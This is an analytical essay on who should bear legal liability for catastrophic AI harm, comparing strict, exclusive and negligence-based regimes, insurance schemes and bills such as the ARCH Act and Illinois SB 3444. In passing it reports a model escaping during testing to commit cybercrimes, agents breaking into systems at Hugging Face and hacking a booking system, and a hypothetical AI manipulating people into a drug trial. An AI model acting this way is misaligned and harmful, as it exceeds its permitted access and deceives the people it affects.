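Insurance can make a company careless, since someone else will pay for its mistakes. It can also make a company safer if the insurer inspects it, sets conditions and charges more for dangerous behavior. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the gain in safety outweighs the added carelessness. He finds the most potential in catastrophes that harm people who, unlike customers, cannot influence the company by refusing to buy a product they think is unsafe. One of his examples, a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes, matches much of what happened at Hugging Face the following July.

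An insurer can reduce its losses by preventing accidents or by helping its client avoid liability for them, and the second may be cheaper. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives an example from cyber insurance. After a breach, insurers sometimes provide lawyers who prevent outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a frank report could become evidence of negligence. The company then learns less from the attack. If victims did not have to prove negligence, insurers would have less reason to withhold such reports.

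Negligence rules can also discourage an insurer from raising safety standards. Courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covers every frontier developer and pays for research that produces a better safeguard, any client that has not yet adopted it looks careless, and the insurer may have to pay for that client's accidents. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay for those accidents anyway, so it has no reason to hold the safeguard back.

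These benefits come from strict liability, and a law could provide them without shielding anyone else in the chain from liability. Exclusive liability adds less, though it could concentrate the available insurance on one party and lower premiums. Trout also argues that channeling can protect insurers, since courts sometimes hold them liable for safety services they have provided, and fear of this can deter them from providing any.

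His model is also limited to accidents that only one party can prevent, and he leaves accidents that depend on the care of two parties to later research. He explicitly does not argue that developers are the least-cost avoiders, though he sees a growing consensus among scholars that they are. His case for insurers as regulators strongly supports making developers strictly liable, but it doesn't show how much exempting deployers, as exclusive liability would, might reduce safety.

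The historical evidence is encouraging but inconclusive. Trout points to workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made American employers liable for injuries without proof of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over those years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved about right, even though they had very little data.

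Trout cites two skeptics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that rewards safer companies. He accepts that insurers may struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one when the technology changes every few months. But he argues that they could still charge more to developers that operate on a larger scale, and that this would discourage reckless expansion. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, although he finished the research before he joined.

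He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. The weaker one would require many developers and deployers to carry around $100 million each for a wide range of harms. Insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The better one would require only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion each, specifically for catastrophes. An insurer that could lose that much on one client has good reason to send engineers to inspect it.

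### Weil's case for strict liability that others can share

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, also wants developers to be strictly liable, but he would neither cap their liability nor shield anyone else from it. He argues that negligence law examines only a small part of a defendant's conduct. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, not whether it should have trained and released the model at all. When nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, a developer could follow every accepted practice, release something very dangerous and owe its victims nothing.

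Weil would treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He believes courts could do this without legislation. Ryan Calo expects them to refuse. If he is right, supporters would need legislation.

In one of Weil's examples, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Weil describes this as a risk that both AI developers and drug companies take when they decide to train and deploy such a system. He does not suggest protecting the drug company from liability, so it still has reason to supervise the trial.

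He also proposes punitive damages for near misses, because no court could collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system. If a smaller accident shows that a developer was running such a risk, the developer would pay extra for the catastrophe that might have happened. Suppose the catastrophe would cost *H* and courts can expect *n* near misses for each one. Damages of *H*/*n* after every near miss would, on average, charge the developer the full cost of the risk. But this works only if the developer can pay *H*/*n* each time. If the most it can pay, with insurance, is *K*, the method can cover catastrophes only up to

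*H* = *nK*.

In a 2025 article, Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Punitive damages could then cover a loss of $20 trillion if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, which is Weil's more hopeful figure, but only $200 billion if there are 10. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release.

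Weil and Trout disagree mainly about what liability is for. Weil argues that a cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims. In his view, regulators know how to make a reactor safe without relying on liability, but nobody can yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe. Trout also wants liability to prevent accidents, but he relies on insurers to turn it into inspections and safety requirements, and insurers want limits on the risk they cover. Trout and colleagues note in a report that barring punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure. The report lists Weil as a contributor and records his opposing view.

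### How the ARCH Act chooses who is liable

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable under state law. The Future of Life Institute's July summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), explains that the bill does not require proof of fault because a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices, and victims can't see it.

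The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which Tsalidis defines as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Many small accidents can add up to a catastrophe over twelve months. Victims of a $900 million accident would have to rely on ordinary law and perhaps prove negligence, unlike victims of a $1.1 billion accident. Someone who sues early may not know which rules apply. Nuclear law avoids these problems by making the operator liable for small accidents as well as large ones.

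A company is a frontier AI developer if it has carried out or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and also "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. The bill brackets the figure so that each state can choose its own. The definition includes parent companies and others that manage AI development from day to day, but excludes passive investors, lenders and individual board members. The institute's summary is broader than the bill, describing the liable companies as those that "train or control" the models. Under the bill, a company that bought a finished frontier model and took over running it would qualify only if it, or a company in the same group, had also done a training run of that size.

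If several frontier developers are jointly and severally liable, one that pays the victims can seek contribution from the others. The court would consider how much each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much it shaped the model's deployment, and how close its actions were to the accident. A developer whose role in the harm was too remote would be excluded. Separate provisions cover published model weights and firms that only modify a model. Most of those firms would not be liable.

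The bill exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, users, firms that build models into their own products, suppliers of datasets and software tools, and universities. Some exemptions have conditions. A cloud provider, for example, loses its exemption if it directs or materially shapes the design, training or release of the model.

An exempt party must also be independent of the developer, so a developer can't escape liability by selling its model through a subsidiary and calling the subsidiary a deployer. A party isn't independent if it and the developer are under common control, meaning common day-to-day authority over AI development. A cloud company that owns a large stake in a developer and rents it most of its servers could remain exempt, as long as it leaves decisions about the models to the developer.

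The bill preserves claims under other laws and adds one new claim, for strict liability after a catastrophe, against a class of companies. Victims can't sue a nuclear supplier in a Paris Convention country, but they could still sue an exempt deployer under those other laws, though in many cases they would have to prove that it was at fault.

A developer that paid the victims might also try to recover from a negligent deployer under a state's general rules on contribution. The bill mentions contribution only among developers and doesn't address whether other claims are possible.

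The bill's ban on shifting the cost to customers by contract covers any term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the bill. The institute is concerned that developers use their bargaining power to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or repair the model. But read literally, the clause would also cancel the insurance that Trout wants to make compulsory, because an insurer is someone other than a frontier developer and a liability policy is a contract to indemnify and defend. That is almost certainly unintended, and one sentence exempting insurers would fix it. The bill does not require insurance or cap the developer's liability to victims.

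### The $12 billion accident under both rules

Trout's proposal quickly settles who is liable in the shipping case. The victims claim against the developer and prove that the agent corrupted their records and what that cost them. They don't first have to establish whether the fault lay in the original training, the fine-tuning or the deployer's permissions. The developer can pay up to $20 billion, so it covers the whole loss if the legal cap is at least $12 billion.

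A right to recover from the other firms might make the deployer more careful, but the developer would still pay most of the money. The modifier, deployer and cloud provider could pay $2.45 billion between them. If the developer won against all three and collected that full amount, it would still bear $9.55 billion.

Under the ARCH Act, the victims would first have to show that the accident was a catastrophe as the bill defines it. Their losses are far above the $1 billion threshold, but the threshold counts only property damage. Lawyers could argue at length about whether corrupted records are damaged property, and lost sales probably aren't. The victims might do better to argue that the agent significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, since the records concerned freight and payments. If they succeed, the developer owes them the full $12 billion. They can also sue the deployer for negligence,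 but would have little reason to when the developer can pay.

The two rules produce very different results if the developer is poorer. Suppose it could pay only $3 billion, including insurance. Under exclusive liability, the victims would recover 25 cents for each dollar they lost, and the deployer would keep its $2 billion even if it had been grossly careless. Under the ARCH Act, victims who proved the deployer's negligence could collect that $2 billion too, for a total of $5 billion, or about 42 cents on the dollar. But they would have to go through the long investigation that channeling is supposed to spare them. Exclusive liability is therefore much easier to defend if the law also ensures that the developer can pay.

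### Whether developers could pay

Developers currently have little insurance compared with a $12 billion loss. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is only 2.5% of that loss. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the lawsuits it already faced. The cover might not apply at all, because policies commonly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, according to Trout (2025).

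Most of the money would have to come from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' funds to settle claims, and Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that OpenAI had raised $60 billion. But companies raise money to spend it, and investors may not provide more after a disaster. In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, but that it would probably bankrupt the smaller startups. The outcome for OpenAI, in Trout's judgment, was uncertain.

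His figures are already out of date. He put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, but Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported revenue of $17 billion in three months and commitments to about $895 billion of future spending. A developer can have high revenue and still be unable to find $12 billion at short notice. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers could compete with the victims for what was left.

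Buying more insurance would be difficult. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable, and has difficulty meeting five more. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. The owner of a single-reactor site pays about 0.2% for its $500 million policy. Above $500 million, Trout expects the market to fail unless the government steps in or developers insure one another.

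A developer might instead set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* lists evaluating captive insurance as a duty. Trout would not let captives satisfy an insurance requirement. A captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent, and if the developer fails, the captive's money may be all the victims have.

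Deployers' insurance may not cover the shortfall either. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a model provider, because one such failure could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. This exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it makes victims more dependent on the developer for compensation.

For catastrophes, Trout and colleagues sketch several layers of cover. Private insurers would provide some of the money. More would come from a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the frontier developers, and from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The government would cover losses too large for the private layers. Trout and colleagues give no amounts for the layers, but they expect losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private markets but not overwhelm them. A $12 billion accident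 is near the bottom of that range, so these layers could probably cover it if they existed.

The mutual would be harder to finance than the nuclear industry's shared layer because there are so few frontier developers. If private insurance paid the first $500 million of a $12 billion loss, the remaining $11.5 billion would cost the owners of America's 95 reactors about $121 million per reactor. Six developers splitting it equally would each pay about $1.9 billion. Because they would pay for one another's accidents, developers would have a strong reason to inspect one another's safety work. But the developer whose model caused the damage would bear only a sixth of the shared cost.

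## The case for the party that runs the system, or one appointed by law

A developer sells thousands of businesses access to one model. Each business, as the deployer, picks the task, gives the agent its permissions and earns the revenue. Some lawyers therefore think liability belongs with whoever controls the system while it is in use, much as a haulage company is responsible for its trucks even though another company built them.

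### Frontend and backend operators

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the European Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommends strict liability for the operator of technologies that can cause significant harm in public places. The operator is the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. The group had self-driving cars and delivery robots in mind.

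The panel also considered making the owner or the producer liable. It recognized that malfunctions will cause most accidents once cars drive themselves, and that the producer may be able to prevent those accidents most cheaply. But the owner still decides when, where and why to use the car. If producers had to insure against every accident, owners would pay for the insurance anyway through the price of the car. The panel preferred the word "operator" because it could cover either party.

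One system can have two operators. The frontend operator is the person who mainly decides on and benefits from the technology's use, such as the owner who sends a self-driving car on a shopping trip. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. For the same car, this is the company that keeps updating the software and maps and decides when the car needs maintenance. A company that runs its own fleet of driverless taxis may be both.

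If there are two operators, strict liability falls on the one with more control over the risk. The panel did not want to base this on who benefits more, because benefit is often hard to measure. Control comes in degrees, from switching a system on to setting its destination or shaping its algorithms. As systems become more autonomous, the person who starts them has less control, so liability tends to shift toward the backend operator. The operator that pays can seek recourse from others who contributed to the risk, and victims can still sue anyone who was at fault.

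A developer that runs a frontier model behind its own interface closely resembles a backend operator, because it can change the model overnight and usually charges by use. In the hypothetical shipping case, the deployer is the frontend operator and the developer is probably a backend operator, while the modifier's role is unclear. A court would have to weigh the deployer's control over the agent's permissions against the developer's control over the model's behavior. The victims would have up to $20 billion to claim against if the court chose the developer, and $2 billion if it chose the deployer.

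The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recognised that a test of which operator has "more control" would create uncertainty, and advised legislators to decide in advance which operator is liable. With highly automated cars, for example, legislators could choose the provider that runs the system and enters the car in a national register. If a car had several backend operators, one of them would have to be the designated operator.

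The panel's strict liability might not cover the shipping agent. The panel meant it mainly for machines that move among the public, especially heavy or fast ones, and noted that strict liability typically covers physical harm but not purely financial loss. Another of its proposals might help the victims more. It would apply when several firms contract to supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit" and a victim can show that at least one part caused the harm in a way that creates liability, but not which one. All the firms that might be liable would then be jointly and severally liable. To decide whether parts form one unit, courts would consider how closely they depend on one another and whether the firms marketed them together. The fine-tuned model and the agent built on it might well qualify, but the victims would still need a legal ground for liability, such as a defect or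 carelessness.

### The Parliament's resolution and the withdrawn directive

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on operators' liability. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study requested by the Parliament's legal affairs committee, describes how the Parliament's draft departed from the experts' rule. The draft kept the frontend and backend operators but made them jointly and severally liable, instead of holding liable only the one with more control. An operator that paid could recover from the others in proportion to their responsibility.

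Operators of AI systems for listed high-risk uses would have been strictly liable for harm, except in cases of force majeure (extraordinary events beyond their control), and would have had to carry insurance. For other systems, the law would have presumed the operator was at fault unless the operator could prove it had taken proper care.

The draft also capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. People harmed by the same operation of a system would have had to share the capped amount. If the shipping agent had been on the high-risk list and a court had treated the whole failure as one operation, the thousands of businesses would have shared €1 million, roughly one ten-thousandth of their losses. With a cap that low, making more firms liable does little for victims.

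In 2022 the Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have left victims to rely on national laws that require proof of fault. To help them, it would have required companies to disclose evidence and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the harm. Bertolini thought these presumptions would achieve little because claimants had to prove so much before they could use them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and it later did so, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. This left the EU with a revised Product Liability Directive and various national laws, but no general rule that makes one operator liable for harm from AI.

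### Bertolini's single point of claim

Bertolini proposed a "single entry point for litigation" in an earlier study, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020). In his 2025 study, he explains why joint and several liability is not enough. The word "operator" could cover many firms, and victims would still need to find out which of them was liable. For an automated car, the operators might include the manufacturer, the mechanic, the network provider and the company that runs a connected road.

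Bertolini compares two kinds of uncertainty about what caused a harm. In a standard law school example, two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a third hunter, but nobody can tell whose it was. Making both pay is reasonable because both did the same dangerous thing. Bertolini then imagines a man with two AI-controlled prosthetic arms who dies when his car leaves the road. The man may have made a mistake, the arms may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced them badly. Unlike the hunters' shots, these possible causes differ in kind, and some could have combined while others would rule one another out.

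Joint and several liability assumes that every defendant is at least partly liable, but in such a case nobody knows whether that is true. A law could instead make every operator liable simply for being an operator. But each would then need to insure against the whole accident, including risks it did not control. The lawmakers who wrote nuclear liability rules wanted to avoid this duplication of insurance.

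Bertolini would instead make a single operator strictly liable for high-risk AI. He thinks this should be the party best placed both to reduce the risk and to manage the cost of the harm that still happens. In practice, he chooses the last party to come into contact with the victim, provided that it controlled the AI system and used it to offer a product or service. In most business uses of AI, including the shipping case, this is the deployer.

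The deployer could then recover money from firms further up the supply chain. A person who loses €500 because of a faulty AI service is unlikely to sue the company that trained the model. A deployer that has paid 10,000 such people has €5 million at stake and evidence of a repeated fault, so it can bring one large claim. It can also negotiate with its supplier, buy insurance covering all its customers and spread the cost through its prices. Bertolini opposes caps on liability because the same limit could be far too high for a household gadget and far too low for automated trading.

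This system works well for small, frequent harms. The victim knows whom to ask for compensation, and the two companies argue about the technical cause later. But the deployer must be able to pay the victim before it recovers anything from the other company, which is realistic for 10,000 losses of €500 but much less realistic for a $12 billion accident.

Bertolini also expects less from liability than Trout and Weil do. He sees no evidence that product liability has led companies to invest more in safety, and relies on safety regulation and companies' reputations for that. If he is right, the liable party only has to be easy to find and able to manage the cost, even if another party could prevent the harm more cheaply. But Weil defends strict liability because nobody yet knows how to write good safety rules for frontier AI. Bertolini's argument is weaker for frontier AI, since it relies on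 regulators to get companies to invest in safety.

He is also less committed to a single operator than his main argument suggests. He would accept the EU AI Act's terms, under which a "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system in its professional work. He would prefer to make both liable, and suggests joint and several liability as extra protection for victims. He thinks simple facts would usually show which one the victim had dealt with. But if the law made both liable for every accident, insurers would again have to cover the same loss twice.

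### Protecting developers from claims over misuse

Some proposals would remove claims against the developer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests protecting frontier developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models if the developers volunteer for private safety inspections. Ball was then a policy researcher. In June 2026, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI had hired him as head of strategic futures.

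Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Each body would certify the developers that met its standards and audit them every year. A developer would lose its protection if it broke those standards or acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke that body's licence. Every developer the body had certified would then lose its protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

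Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Victims of a phone scam can't sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines cause a fire, but not for what its customers do with the power. He argues that this limit on liability matters even more for AI because intelligence plays a part in almost everything people do. A court might have trouble finding a misuse that the developer could not have foreseen.

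Ball also worries that lawyers will sue the richest company instead of the most responsible one. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame. Lawsuits are expensive too. Ball reports estimates that victims receive only about half of what tort cases pay out, compared with about 85% under the US compensation program for vaccine injuries. He also fears that one bad ruling by a judge or jury with no expertise could delay American AI development by months while China continues.

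The comparison with electricity is convincing when a criminal asks a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, but less so when an agent carries out an ordinary instruction in a harmful way, because electricity takes no steps of its own. Ball's plan allows for this difference by protecting developers only from claims over misuse. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, including one that escaped during internal testing, so the plan would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face break-in.

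It might not protect the developer in the shipping case either, since the deployer was using the agent for its intended purpose. The developer's lawyers would probably argue, though, that giving the agent such broad permissions was a misuse. Ball also suggests a weaker version in which full protection ends above some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the protection could end completely, or courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

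Inspections may replace some of the pressure that liability puts on developers to be careful, and they can work before anyone gets hurt, but they don't compensate victims. If a certified developer's customer deliberately misuses a model and has no money, Ball's plan leaves the victims with nobody to collect from unless the developer was at least grossly negligent.

California considered a similar exchange. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early draft that gave civil immunity for harm from any AI model or application that an approved private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists a weaker version, in which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The law California enacted in September 2026 kept the idea of independent inspectors, but its official summary mentions no protection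 from liability.

### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill offered developers broader protection and required much less of them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), a frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow that protocol before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety assessments. It could have skipped both documents if it did not reasonably expect the model's abilities or risks to differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

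A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Ordinary law would have applied below these thresholds, so a careless developer might have had to pay for a smaller accident but not for a catastrophe. The ARCH Act, by contrast, makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

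OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), its spokesperson said such approaches focus on serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also warned against a patchwork of state rules and called for a federal framework. This is a fair argument for uniform safety rules, but it doesn't justify exempting a developer that has been careless, but not reckless, from paying for a catastrophe.

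Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill took a very weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass. By May, OpenAI was saying it did not support the liability protection. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said some people had mistaken its silence on that provision for support. The bill's sponsor had earlier called it "an initiative of OpenAI."

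The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the bill did not get out of committee before the deadline. On May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. The governor signed it on July 6, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. SB 315 requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire independent auditors.

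In the shipping case, SB 3444 would have protected a developer that met its conditions if the agent's act would have been a crime for a person and the lost records counted as damage to property rights. The developer would then have owed nothing unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Oddly, it would have had no protection if the agent had merely made an innocent-looking mistake. The bill appointed no one else to pay in place of the developer, the richest defendant. The victims of the apparent crime could still have sued the other three firms, but they would have recovered at most $2.45 billion, even if they had proved that all three were at fault.

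### What a deployer can test and what it can pay

The main objection to moving liability away from developers is that deployers and users cannot test the model properly or pay for a catastrophe. Ball's own paper supports the point about testing. He lists the main safety tasks for frontier AI, including checking the training data, making models hard to manipulate and monitoring how people use them, and writes that only the developer could take primary responsibility for any of them.

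A deployer can reduce the risk of harm by testing an agent on copies of its records, limiting the payments the agent can make and requiring a person to approve unusual changes. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would require operators to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. These are good reasons to hold a careless deployer liable for its own mistakes. But a model may behave well in a hundred trials and fail in a situation that none of them covered, and a deployer without access to the model's training has little chance of knowing which situations to test.

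An ordinary user can do even less. The Australian man who wanted a place in a fitness class could have given his agent clearer instructions, but he could hardly have tested whether it would hack the booking system. Strict liability for users would make him pay for a failure he had no practical way to predict.

The deployer's inability to pay in full is the more serious problem in the $12 billion case. Suppose the law makes the deployer alone liable and bars claims against the other firms. The deployer has $2 billion in assets and insurance, so the victims recover at most about 17 cents on the dollar. The developer keeps its $20 billion, even if an error it made in training the system caused the whole accident. This deployer is also unusually rich. If it had only $50 million, the victims would recover less than half a cent on the dollar.

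A right of recourse doesn't readily solve this. The deployer could usually recover money from the developer only after paying the victims, and a $12 billion liability would bankrupt it first. The people managing the bankruptcy might bring the claim and pass on some of the money years later. A legislature could let the victims take over the deployer's claim, but they would then have to sue the developer and prove what went wrong, which making a single party liable was supposed to spare them.

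The deployer also could not buy another $10 billion of insurance. Even at the lowest rate that insurers quoted to Trout, this would cost $600 million a year, and those insurers were offering far less than $10 billion of cover.

Because the deployer's assets are limited, it also puts less pressure on the developer to make the model safer. Suppose a safer version of the model would reduce the risk by as much as human approval would in the earlier example. It would again be worth $60 million a year to society but only $10 million to the deployer. If it cost $30 million more a year, the deployer would choose the more dangerous version.

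### Laws that appoint the liable party

Some laws appoint the responsible party before an accident, so courts do not have to work out who was in control. Under nuclear law, a public authority designates the operator. Britain's rules for self-driving cars and the international rules on oil spills also appoint the responsible party in advance, but in different ways.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if the vehicle passes a safety test. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity," a company that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This company could be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be reputable, financially sound and able to carry out its duties, which include making sure the vehicle continues to meet the test.

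The act also provides for a licensed operator on journeys where nobody on board can take over. This operator must detect and deal with problems along the way. A software company might therefore answer to the regulator for a taxi's driving, while a fleet company answers for rescuing a taxi that stops on a railway crossing. In the expert group's terms, the software company is a backend operator and the fleet company is closer to a frontend operator. The act gives each its own duties, regardless of which has more control.

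These duties mostly concern safety regulation. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, determines who pays victims first. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims. They must prove that the car caused their injury or damage, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then seek repayment from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims keep any claims they have against other parties.

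This is close to Bertolini's single point of claim, but the first payment comes from an insurer instead of a deployer that might go bankrupt. An insurer that has paid for many similar crashes also has the records, money and lawyers to pursue a manufacturer. The rule relies on insurance that British drivers already had to buy before cars could drive themselves, and on number plates, which let a victim identify the car and find its insurer. A motor insurer can also easily afford the loss from a typical crash.

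The law on oil spills makes a ship's registered owner strictly liable for pollution, even if someone else runs the ship. Governments negotiated the convention that set this rule after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England in 1967. Under the current version, from 1992, victims can't claim pollution damage from the crew, the ship's manager or operator, or a company that charters the ship, unless that party caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. The owner may have rented the ship out and have little influence over its voyages, but victims can find its name in a public register.

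The owner can still seek recourse from others, whereas a nuclear operator usually needs a contract that allows it. The oil convention also gives less protection to parties that behave very badly. After the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, France's highest court held the oil company Total liable because it had been reckless. The convention does not list shipbuilders among the protected parties, so the owner is the main target for claims but not always the only one. The United States did not join the convention, and its Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes both a ship's owner and its operator responsible.

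A shipowner is often a company with almost no assets except a single ship, which may have sunk by the time victims make their claims. The convention therefore requires insurance for any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Each ship must carry a certificate of this insurance, and ports in member countries can turn away ships without one. If the owner's insurance is not enough, an international fund pays more, using contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. Countries can join a further fund that raises the total to roughly $1 billion per spill. The law can appoint a party with few assets because insurers and these funds can pay the victims.

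### What appointment would require for general-purpose AI

Each of these laws depends on public arrangements that general-purpose AI mostly lacks. The table shows what an equivalent might look like.

| Law | Who is appointed | What the law relies on | Possible equivalent for general-purpose AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A company responsible for the vehicle's driving and, for some journeys, a licensed operator | Authorisation before use | A regulator approves a model or agent for certain uses and records a responsible firm | A safety test for a system with no fixed task |
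| UK Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | The vehicle's insurer, as first payer | Compulsory insurance and number plates | Each agent has an identifier that leads victims to its insurer | Insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes |
| Oil pollution convention | The registered owner | A public register, insurance certificates and checks at ports | A register of powerful agents, which banks and online platforms check before giving an agent access | Agents that nobody has registered |

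A general-purpose model is difficult to authorise because it has no single task. British regulators can compare a self-driving car with a careful and competent human driver, but the same frontier model might write a school essay, manage a warehouse and search for weaknesses in a bank's software. Passing a test of one task would reveal little about how it performs the others. A regulator could more easily approve particular uses, such as letting an agent move money or control industrial equipment. Each approved use would then have its own appointment, so different firms could be responsible for different uses.

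Registration would help victims find that firm. A business whose records change unexpectedly may see only that someone logged in with a valid password. If every registered agent had to present an identifier when it entered an outside system, the business could look up the responsible firm. Banks, online marketplaces and freight platforms could refuse agents without one, as ports refuse ships without certificates. These checks would not stop an agent that hides its identity or breaks in, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

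Insurance would be the hardest part to copy. Motor insurers cover many crashes that rarely happen together, but one software flaw can affect thousands of customers at once. The oil convention sets the owner's liability by the size of the ship, a measure that doesn't apply to software. Even the largest oil compensation scheme, at roughly $1 billion, would cover only a twelfth of the damage in the shipping case.

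The appointed firm also needs real control and enough money. Otherwise developers and deployers could set up a company with no assets, register it as the responsible party and let it fail after an accident. To prevent this, British law requires checks on the company's finances and its ability to do the job. The Paris Convention's economic-interest rule for nuclear transport serves a similar purpose.

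Suppose a law had barred the shipping agent from changing other companies' payment records until a firm with real control over the agent had accepted responsibility and proved it could pay $12 billion. The deployer could not have qualified, so it would have had to persuade the developer to accept the appointment, probably for a higher fee, or keep the agent away from those records.

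## The case for dividing liability by each party's conduct

Courts can divide liability among firms without the registers, safety tests and insurance needed to appoint a single liable firm in advance. After an accident, they ask what each firm did, whether it took reasonable care and how much any carelessness contributed to the harm. Supporters of this approach doubt that lawmakers can choose the right firm beforehand, because the firm that could have prevented one accident may have had nothing to do with the next.

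Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. Lior thinks firms that host or deploy a model may also deserve a share of the responsibility when their choices contribute to the harm. Ryan Calo, who expects courts to reject strict liability for AI, says negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

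### How negligence law treats each firm

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Yale Journal on Regulation*) defends negligence as the main basis of liability for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose models have so many uses that a rule designed for one kind of danger will fit them badly. The duty to take reasonable care is not limited to one kind of danger. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

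A developer can breach the duty by testing a model too little, or by storing it so carelessly that someone steals it. A deployer might breach it by giving an agent permissions it doesn't need. As an example of a modifier, Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a copy of a developer's model and fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and the model misdiagnoses a patient, the university may be liable. He argues that the developer should not be liable unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless.

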